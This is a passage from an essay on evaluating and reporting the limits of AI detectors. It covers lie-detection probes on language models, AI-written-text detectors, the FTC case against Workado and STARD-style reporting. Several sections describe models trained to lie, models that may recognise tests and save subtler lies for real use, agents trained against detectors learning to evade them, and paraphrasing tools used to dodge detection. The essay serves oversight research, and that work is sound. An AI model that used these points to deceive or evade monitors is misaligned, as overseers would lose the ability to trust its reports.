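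It is less certain that the second model was a fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with an outside one that had the same meaning, the first probe flagged it every time, so the probe may have been responding to the model's particular wording rather than to its beliefs.

The scores give another reason for doubt. Haralambiev scaled them so that the deceptive examples used for calibration averaged 0 and the honest ones averaged 1. The fanatic scored about 10, which is so far from both groups that it looks more like a sign of an unfamiliar input than strong evidence of honesty.

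Haralambiev also proves that no efficient method could detect some models of this kind. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, determines which inputs set off the harmful behaviour. A detector that could predict those inputs better than chance would break the cryptography. But the trigger in the experiment was the topic of weight, and Haralambiev leaves open whether justifications ever produce triggers as complex as the proof assumes. The case for listing this limit therefore rests on the definition of a lie, and the proof adds little for today's models.

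### Assumptions that can stop holding

An assumption that was true when a detector was tested may stop being true after the next update to the model the detector observes. For example, the judge model that Cooney and colleagues tested reads the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its answer. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 for the four models that don't reason in writing before they answer: Llama 3.3 70B, two Gemma 3 models and Gemma 2 9B. For every other model it was at least 0.74, and usually above 0.9.

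Low capability probably isn't the main reason, although the four models are also among the less capable ones. Two small Qwen3 models that can reason in writing have almost the same capability rating as Llama 3.3 70B, and the judge scored 0.85 and 0.87 on them.

The judge's makers should therefore say that its results hold only while the model writes out its reasoning and that reasoning shows what the model believes. They should also say how to check this, for example by running the judge on a fixed set of known lies after every model update. Cooney and colleagues didn't tell the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning, so the judge's performance under that instruction belongs under "not tested".

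An automatic alarm can check some of a detector's assumptions. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, built one for a simulated decision-making system that faced three levels of demand. The alarm compared new data with reference data from the middle level. In a test on 45 batches of data with no planted faults, it went off for none of the 15 batches at the middle level and for 29 of the 30 at the other two. Those 29 alarms correctly signalled that conditions no longer matched the reference, though counting them as false alarms would give a rate of 64%. Such an alarm shows that the detector needs new reference data, and it shouldn't count as evidence of a fault.

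### Correct labels that mislead

A detector can follow its rule exactly and still mislead readers about what happened. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. One detector looked for repeated calculations to report whether an agent had checked the calculator.

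Suppose the calculator returns 29 when the right value is 30, and the agent carries on with 30 without using the calculator again. The detector reports no check, which is correct by its rule. But a reader would probably conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator, when it had quietly corrected the mistake. Across eight models, agents quietly corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the software could trace. These shares are approximate because the software relied partly on keywords to find the corrections.

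The rule also caused the opposite error, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calculations and the detector counted the repeats as checks. One of the researchers reviewed 81 of the detector's verdicts and agreed with 67 (83%), but a detector that never reported a check would have matched the reviewer's judgment 75 times. The detector had reported 16 checks, and the reviewer accepted only four. Two other people labelled a random sample without seeing the verdicts and agreed with each other not much more often than chance would predict, so the target, "checking", may itself need a clearer definition.

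Adeniji and colleagues propose attaching a short record to every label. For the calculator example, it might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | No check |
| Evidence | One calculator call, which returned 29; the next step used 30 |
| Did the detector's question apply? | Yes, the calculator had returned a wrong value |
| Was the run cut short? | No |
| Known risk | The rule can't see a correction made without a second call |
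| Human correction | The agent recovered without using the calculator again |

The human correction stands beside the original label and doesn't replace it, so readers can see how often the detector needed correcting.

The question about applicability matters more for another of their detectors, which reported whether a wrong value had affected later steps. The detector can't determine this if neither the wrong value nor the right one appears again. In a pilot with one model, this left 12 of 17 faults undecided. The researchers then improved the detector, and on the same runs the number fell to 2. If they had counted the undecided cases as "no effect", improving the detector would have made the model seem to change.

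Recording whether a run was cut short can matter just as much. One model's accuracy on a chemistry task was 52% if server failures counted as wrong answers, and 97% on the runs the server handled properly.

### What abstention costs

Makers can have a detector abstain on inputs for which they know it has too little evidence. Zhu and Chang did this in their simulation, which had 24 components and three levels of demand, or 72 combinations to check for faults. Their evaluator gave a verdict only if it had enough observations of a component in at least 14 of 15 batches. It applied this rule first to the healthy reference data, which removed 17 combinations, and then to matched pairs of reference and current data, which removed one more and left 54.

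For those 54, "not detected" means that the evaluator had enough data and found no stable sign of a fault. For the other 18, the evaluator had made no usable comparison. A report that put both groups under "no fault found" would make the 18 look safer than the evidence showed.

When the planted faults affected about 95% of a component's normal activity, the evaluator detected all 54 on which it gave a verdict. It was supposed to check 72, so its detection rate was 100% of the cases it judged but 75% of all cases. Zhu and Chang recommend reporting both kinds of figure.

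For a detector with a yes-or-no verdict, the two rates are related as follows:

TPR over all cases = share of positive cases that get a verdict × TPR among those cases

If a detector can abstain, its makers should report its coverage (the share of cases on which it gives a verdict) both overall and separately for cases with and without the property it detects. Suppose a lie detector receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain lies. It abstains on 200 short reports, including 40 with lies, and catches 54 of the other 60. Its makers could truthfully say that it gives a verdict on 80% of reports and catches 90% of the lies it judges, even though it judges only 60% of the lies and so catches only 54% of all lies.

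They should also say what happens to the 200 reports without a verdict. Reading them all takes someone's time, but if nobody reads them, abstaining has the same effect as clearing them. Zhu and Chang warn that abstentions may be concentrated in rare conditions, so that the people affected never get a proper check. They tested a single simulator and advise against copying their cut-offs into other systems.

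### Conditions of use in driving safety

Engineers who work on automated driving already tie performance targets to operating conditions. The international standard ISO 21448 requires them to evaluate how a system responds to "triggering conditions", specific circumstances that can set off hazardous behaviour. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied software that finds cars in laser scans of the road. It discards uncertain detections so that on average no more than 1% of those it keeps in each scan are wrong. They chose the threshold for discarding detections in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested it unchanged in another, such as rain.

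Each test ends in one of three main outcomes, and each outcome has a next step.

| Outcome | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The data show that the target is met | Use the threshold there, provided that enough real cars still get through |
| Not applicable | The data show that the target is missed | Choose a new threshold, restrict where the vehicle may drive, or add another safeguard |
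| Not determined | The data don't settle it | Record more independent data and treat the condition as unverified |

When a threshold still met the 1% limit in a new condition, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The label "applicable" is therefore not much use unless it comes with the share of real cars that the software still reports. The same is true of a lie detector's accuracy when its coverage isn't given.

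A stable AUROC didn't guarantee a stable error rate. In one comparison, AUROC was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, but the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% at a threshold chosen to limit that share to 10%.

These results treat every scan as independent, although scans from the same drive are very similar. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests showed whether a target was met, down from 168. Under the zero-failure rule behind 3/n, the 1% limit requires at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, all without a wrong detection. One dataset had 150 recordings for both steps combined and the other had 45, too few even to choose a threshold, so the tests of that limit ended in a fourth outcome, "no threshold selected". The makers of AI detectors could use the three outcomes in the table for conditions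 such as language, text length or type of lie.

### A specimen statement

Cooney and colleagues published enough about their Did-You-Lie probe for a reader to write a full statement of its limits. The operator asks a model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the model's activations at its yes or no answer. A statement of the probe's limits might read as follows.

- **Target:** answers that the model believes to be false when it gives them, whatever its motive.
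- **Tested:** lies about trivia, told under instruction by 31 open models. Median balanced accuracy was about 0.81, with a range of 0.68 to 0.93 across models.
- **Tested and failed:** 13 models trained to lie, with a median of 0.65. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe also did worse than chance in two tests by von Klinski and colleagues, one with role-play and one in which the wrong answer obeyed a formatting rule.
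- **Not tested by its makers:** models trained to evade the probe, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, lies learned through other kinds of training, trained lies in models other than Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and a probe built for one model but used on another.
- **Outside the target:** honest mistakes, misleading but true statements, and harmful behaviour that the model believes to be right.
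- **Assumptions:** the model knows at that moment that its answer is false, and the operator can ask the follow-up question and read the activations.
- **Changes that void the claim:** any further training of the model, any use of the probe's score as a training signal, or a new wording of the question, until someone retrains and retests the probe.

The wording of the question matters more than its average effect suggests. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on two other versions, and the median fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. But on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asking about honesty instead of lying lowered balanced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73.

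The finished statement should also give the true and false positive rates for each setting, because balanced accuracy alone doesn't show how many lies the probe misses. If the probe flagged 1% of the honest answers in the tests, the rate its makers aimed for, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean it caught only about 31% of the trained lies (2 × 0.65 − 0.99 = 0.31).

### Do published failures help evaders?

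Stating a detector's failure conditions can help people evade it. If a detector of AI-written text abstains on texts under 300 words, some students will hand in 290. The school can deal with this by having a teacher check every short text. Hiding the limit would mainly hurt honest users, who might treat an unreliable verdict on a short essay as proof. Determined students could still find the limit by trying essays of different lengths.

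Makers can also describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Users need to know that paraphrasing defeats a detector and how often, but they don't need the most effective prompt for doing it. The makers can share that prompt with trusted testers under the same restrictions as access to the detector. Statements about untested cases help evaders even less, because nobody yet knows whether the detector fails there.

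Yang and colleagues warn that using an imperfect detector to train an agent may teach the agent to evade it. This could happen through the scores alone, without the agent reading about the detector's weaknesses, so keeping the statement of failure conditions secret wouldn't prevent it. Including the warning in the statement might, if developers heed it and don't train on the scores.

### Will the statements become boilerplate?

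Many detector makers will probably write generic statements of failure conditions, especially if journals or customers require these statements and nobody checks the contents. One test is whether a sentence would be just as true of a completely different detector. "Performance may vary across domains" would be, so the makers can delete it. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 pass the test because they could only be about the probe being described.

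Zhu and Chang recommend pairing each headline claim with the nearest case it doesn't support, which is hard to do with stock phrases. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the claim might be a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told a model to hide what it believed about the user's gender. The nearest unsupported case is a model that learned the same behaviour in training, on which the probe did worse.

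Even a specific statement does little good if the person using the detector never sees it. Makers can build some limits into the software, so that a detector tested only on English returns "not tested" instead of a score for a French essay.

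## How much evidence does each use of a detector require?

A detector can have the same error rates in two jobs but be good enough for one and harmful in the other, because the consequences of each kind of mistake differ.

| Use | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a miss | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases for a person to check | Some of the checker's time | A case that nobody reads | Flags contain more real cases than a random selection would |
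| Estimating how common something is | Small, if the false positive rate is known | Small, if the true positive rate is known | Accurate error rates for the population being studied |
| Accusing a person | An innocent person may lose a grade, a prize or a job | One offence goes unpunished | A very low false positive rate on people like the accused |
| Clearing a model for release | A delay while developers investigate | A dangerous model goes into use | A very high true positive rate on the lies such a model would tell |

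Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *c* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting on flags does more good than harm, on average, if

precision > c / (b + c)

If catching one hijacked agent is worth the time it takes to read 50 harmless sessions, a precision of 2% is enough. The logistic regression for hijacked agents would meet that threshold, since 7.6% of its alerts were right when 2% of sessions were attacks. If punishing an innocent student is 99 times as bad as catching a cheat is good, precision has to be above 99%. People will disagree about these weights, and a detector's makers can't settle the disagreement, but users can apply their own weights if they know the error rates and roughly know the base rate.

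### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of several tools that help auditors find a model's undesired goals. A moderate signal is enough for this, and the detector can even respond to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as "model M does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". A developer could then use the claim when arguing that the model is safe.

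Auditors have reasons to look for either harmful behaviour or a model's knowledge of its own harmful goal. They ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and a model may have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case even an honest model couldn't report it. But the most dangerous models may need to know their goal in many situations to pursue it consistently without getting caught. One harmful action could also be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, so evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm.

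The strong hope needs a better detector because it relies on the absence of a flag. Suppose auditors think there is a probability *p* that a model knows it has a certain goal and would deny it. They ask, the model denies it, and the detector raises no flag. The probability is now

p × (1 − TPR) / [p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)]

For example, take the Did-You-Lie probe, and suppose that it catches 31% of trained lies and flags 1% of honest answers.

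| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 15% |
| 50% | 97% | 41% |

A flag from this probe is a very good lead, so the probe could be useful to auditors under the weak hope. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that the model is honest. For it to lower the probability that the model is lying from 20% to 5%, the probe would have to catch about 79% of such lies. Lowering it from 50% to 5% would require catching about 95%. Asking the model again may not help much, because whatever made the probe miss the first denial could make it miss the others.

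Even a probe that caught 95% of lies in tests wouldn't be enough, because the developer would also have to show that this rate holds for the model it wants to release. Cooney and colleagues sketch how such an argument might go and look for its weak points. In their sketch, a red team builds models that lie, a blue team tries to catch them, and the blue team's miss rate is the main evidence.

One problem is that verifying beliefs is circular, since the red team can only use lies it can prove are lies. The researchers add that proving a belief by one method may make it easier to detect by others, and nobody knows by how much.

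The model might also recognise that it is being tested. It could then lie in ways that are easy to detect and save its subtler lies for real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this in lie detection, but they think it may be easier to counter here than elsewhere. The red team can easily check whether a model has evaded a detector, so it can train its models to evade it.

Finally, a red team has far less computing power and data than the developer of a leading model, so the developer's training could produce lies that are harder to detect than any the red team can make. Training the red team's models directly against the detector might partly make up for this, though it is unclear how much.

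Cooney and colleagues conclude that the weak hope is still realistic but that no current method comes close to fulfilling the strong one, mainly because their detectors did poorly on trained lies. Even on prompted lies from GLM 5.1, one of the models they tested, the best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 after a lot of tuning. The better probes in *Telling FIBS*, which came out later, make the weak hope more plausible but don't fix any of the weak points in the argument for the strong one.

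### Estimating a share without judging each case

A detector that is too unreliable to judge a single web page can still help to estimate how many pages contain AI-written text, because known error rates can be corrected for. The share of pages that a detector flags is made up of correct and false flags:

flagged share = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

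Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 26% of a set of pages, and that it catches 90% of AI pages and flags 5% of human ones. The estimated share of AI pages is (0.26 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 25%. If the detector actually catches only 80% of AI pages, the estimate rises to 28%. So a detector can make many mistakes and still give a good estimate, as long as the error rates used in the calculation are accurate for those pages.

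Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use a more elaborate version of this correction. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, an open web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on the pages with English text. In tests, Binoculars caught only about 15% of AI text in other languages.

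Almost no web pages contained AI text before 2022, so nearly every flag on a page from that period is a false positive. The researchers used these pages to estimate false positive rates, and four collections of labelled texts to estimate how much AI text the detectors catch. Their statistical model allows false positive rates to differ by language, text length, type of domain and how well connected a site is, and error rates to shift after the early period. The final estimates include the uncertainty about the error rates.

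An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com domains and about 6% for .gov and .edu domains.

Correcting for detector errors matters especially in comparisons like these, because the choice of detector alone could change the apparent gap between domains. The open Pangram model wrongly flags fewer .gov and .edu pages than Binoculars does, but more .com pages. For the years before chatbots were common, the uncorrected flags also put the share of AI text substantially higher than the corrected estimates do.

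The narrow interval depends on the model's assumptions. The labelled texts may be easier or harder to detect than AI text on real web pages, which would shift the estimate, as in the invented example. People may also have started to write more like chatbots since 2022, and we can't use the early pages to measure how often detectors flag such writing. Both problems make the exact figure less certain, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from near zero to 24%.

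None of this makes a flag on a particular page reliable. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026. Days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the study came out. Correcting for average error rates can't help the author, because it doesn't show whether this flag is a mistake.

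### Accusing someone

When a detector is used to accuse people, it makes sense to set a limit on how many innocent people it may flag before asking how much AI text it catches. Jabarian and Imas (2025) call this limit a policy cap in their University of Chicago study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four language models each write 1,992 passages of similar length and content. They then tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa-based detector from 2020 on all of these passages.

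The detectors' scores aren't comparable. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and the RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of them. A policy cap sets a maximum false positive rate, and each detector gets a threshold that keeps it at or below that rate. The table shows how much AI text each detector missed at its threshold, with the range across the four language models.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa detector |
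|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero goes from missing hardly anything to missing everything when the cap on its false positive rate drops from 1% to 0.5%. That rate was 0.71%, or about 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages apparently got the highest possible score, so the only way to stop flagging them was to flag nothing. A university could therefore use GPTZero's scores on these texts with a cap of 1%, but not 0.5%.

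Jabarian and Imas appear to have set the thresholds for their false positive caps on the same passages they used to report the results. At the 0.5% cap, Pangram flagged about 10 of the 1,992 human passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.85%. They also tried a 0.01% cap, but a single false flag in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, so the sample is much too small to test that cap.

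The result at Pangram's fixed threshold of 0.5 is more convincing. Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones. By the 3/n rule, its false positive rate on writing like this is probably below 0.15%. That is much better than detectors' poor reputation suggests.

But about half of the writing tested was excerpts from novels published before 2000, and none of it was student essays or texts that people and AI had written together. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. A school would need to run its own test on essays by the kinds of students it teaches, including those writing in a second language.

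Small error rates also add up over a student's time at university. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays, a student who writes 40 essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.15%, the chance is about 6%. Even at the lower rate, a flag should therefore only prompt a teacher to look at drafts or talk to the student.

Students who cheat with AI can also try to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten passages, depending on the kind of text and the model that wrote it, while Pangram never missed more than 5%. A school that used an easily evaded detector would mostly catch students who hadn't tried to hide their use of AI.

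### Who enforces a standard?

In the United States, a company that advertises a detector's accuracy must have evidence for the claim. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built, trained or tested the model behind its product. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday text, and claimed it also recognised text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

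The 98.3% came from the students' own test on academic text. They had also published results on other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of AI text. Workado presented false positives as an advantage on its website, saying the detector would flag human writing "if it sounds robotic".

The FTC's press release gives 53% as the product's accuracy, but 53.2% is the true positive rate. The release also quotes an official who said that the product did "no better than a coin toss". If the 74.5% accuracy comes from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts as human, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The complaint makes a narrower comparison, which is fairer because many customers wanted to know whether their own AI-written copy would be detected, and the true positive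 rate measures that.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, lasts 20 years. It forbids the company to make any claim about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence" at the time of the claim. The company must keep:

- the test data and the reasons for choosing the methods and measures
- a record of how it kept training data out of the tests
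- its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the expected uses
- the statistical analyses, including tables of correct and incorrect verdicts
- any evidence that contradicts the claim

These records would cover much of what an outsider needs to rebuild a result, but the order doesn't require Workado to publish them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such section, although its definitions still mention one. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint and that a company's evidence could include independent tests.

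The order contains no fine, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. The company can keep selling its detector as long as it makes no unsupported claims about the product. The case depended on advertising, so it is little help against a research paper that overstates a probe's accuracy or a school that treats a flag as proof. NIST can measure how well detectors work, but its pilot study didn't decide who may use them.

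Medical journals can enforce STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. The 2015 version has 30 items. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items for tests that use AI, covering the data, the AI system and fairness.

Much of STARD would work for detectors with little change. Under STARD, researchers should report the test's intended use, whether they chose the threshold in advance, and whether the people who established the true diagnosis knew the test result. They should also report how they handled unclear results and missing cases. That last item would have been useful in the Chicago study, where OriginalityAI did not score some very short passages and the researchers left it out of that comparison.

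Authors who follow STARD also name and justify their reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the disease. For some cancers this is a tissue sample, but lie detection has nothing as good. Diagnostic studies can also recruit patients from the clinics where doctors will use the test, whereas nobody has a supply of dangerous models that lie. A tumour doesn't change to avoid detection, but a student can use StealthGPT to rewrite an essay for that purpose. Detectors therefore need evasion tests and regular retesting, which matter less for most medical tests.

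Like any reporting rule, STARD doesn't set a minimum accuracy. A study of a poor detector could comply fully, and readers could at least see that the detector was poor.

### Would strict rules stifle early research?

New methods usually work badly at first. If journals accepted only detectors good enough to clear a model for release, they would reject every current lie detector, and other researchers would have nothing to improve. The Did-You-Lie probe is far from good enough for a safety claim, but publishing it was worthwhile. *Telling FIBS* later got good results by asking models a similar follow-up question.

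This is a good argument against a single standard for all detectors, but the evidence should still match the claim. A paper that reports a signal in two settings needs evidence about those two settings. A company that tells schools its product can identify cheats needs far more, and a developer that relies on a detector to clear a model needs more still. Some requirements, such as naming the target and releasing the scores, take so little effort that they can apply to everyone.

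The Norwegian students had already met a standard like this. They called their model an academic detector, tested it on other kinds of text, and published the bad results. A rule strict enough to stop its release would have punished the students, who reported the model's limits, even though the false claim came from the company that ignored those limits.
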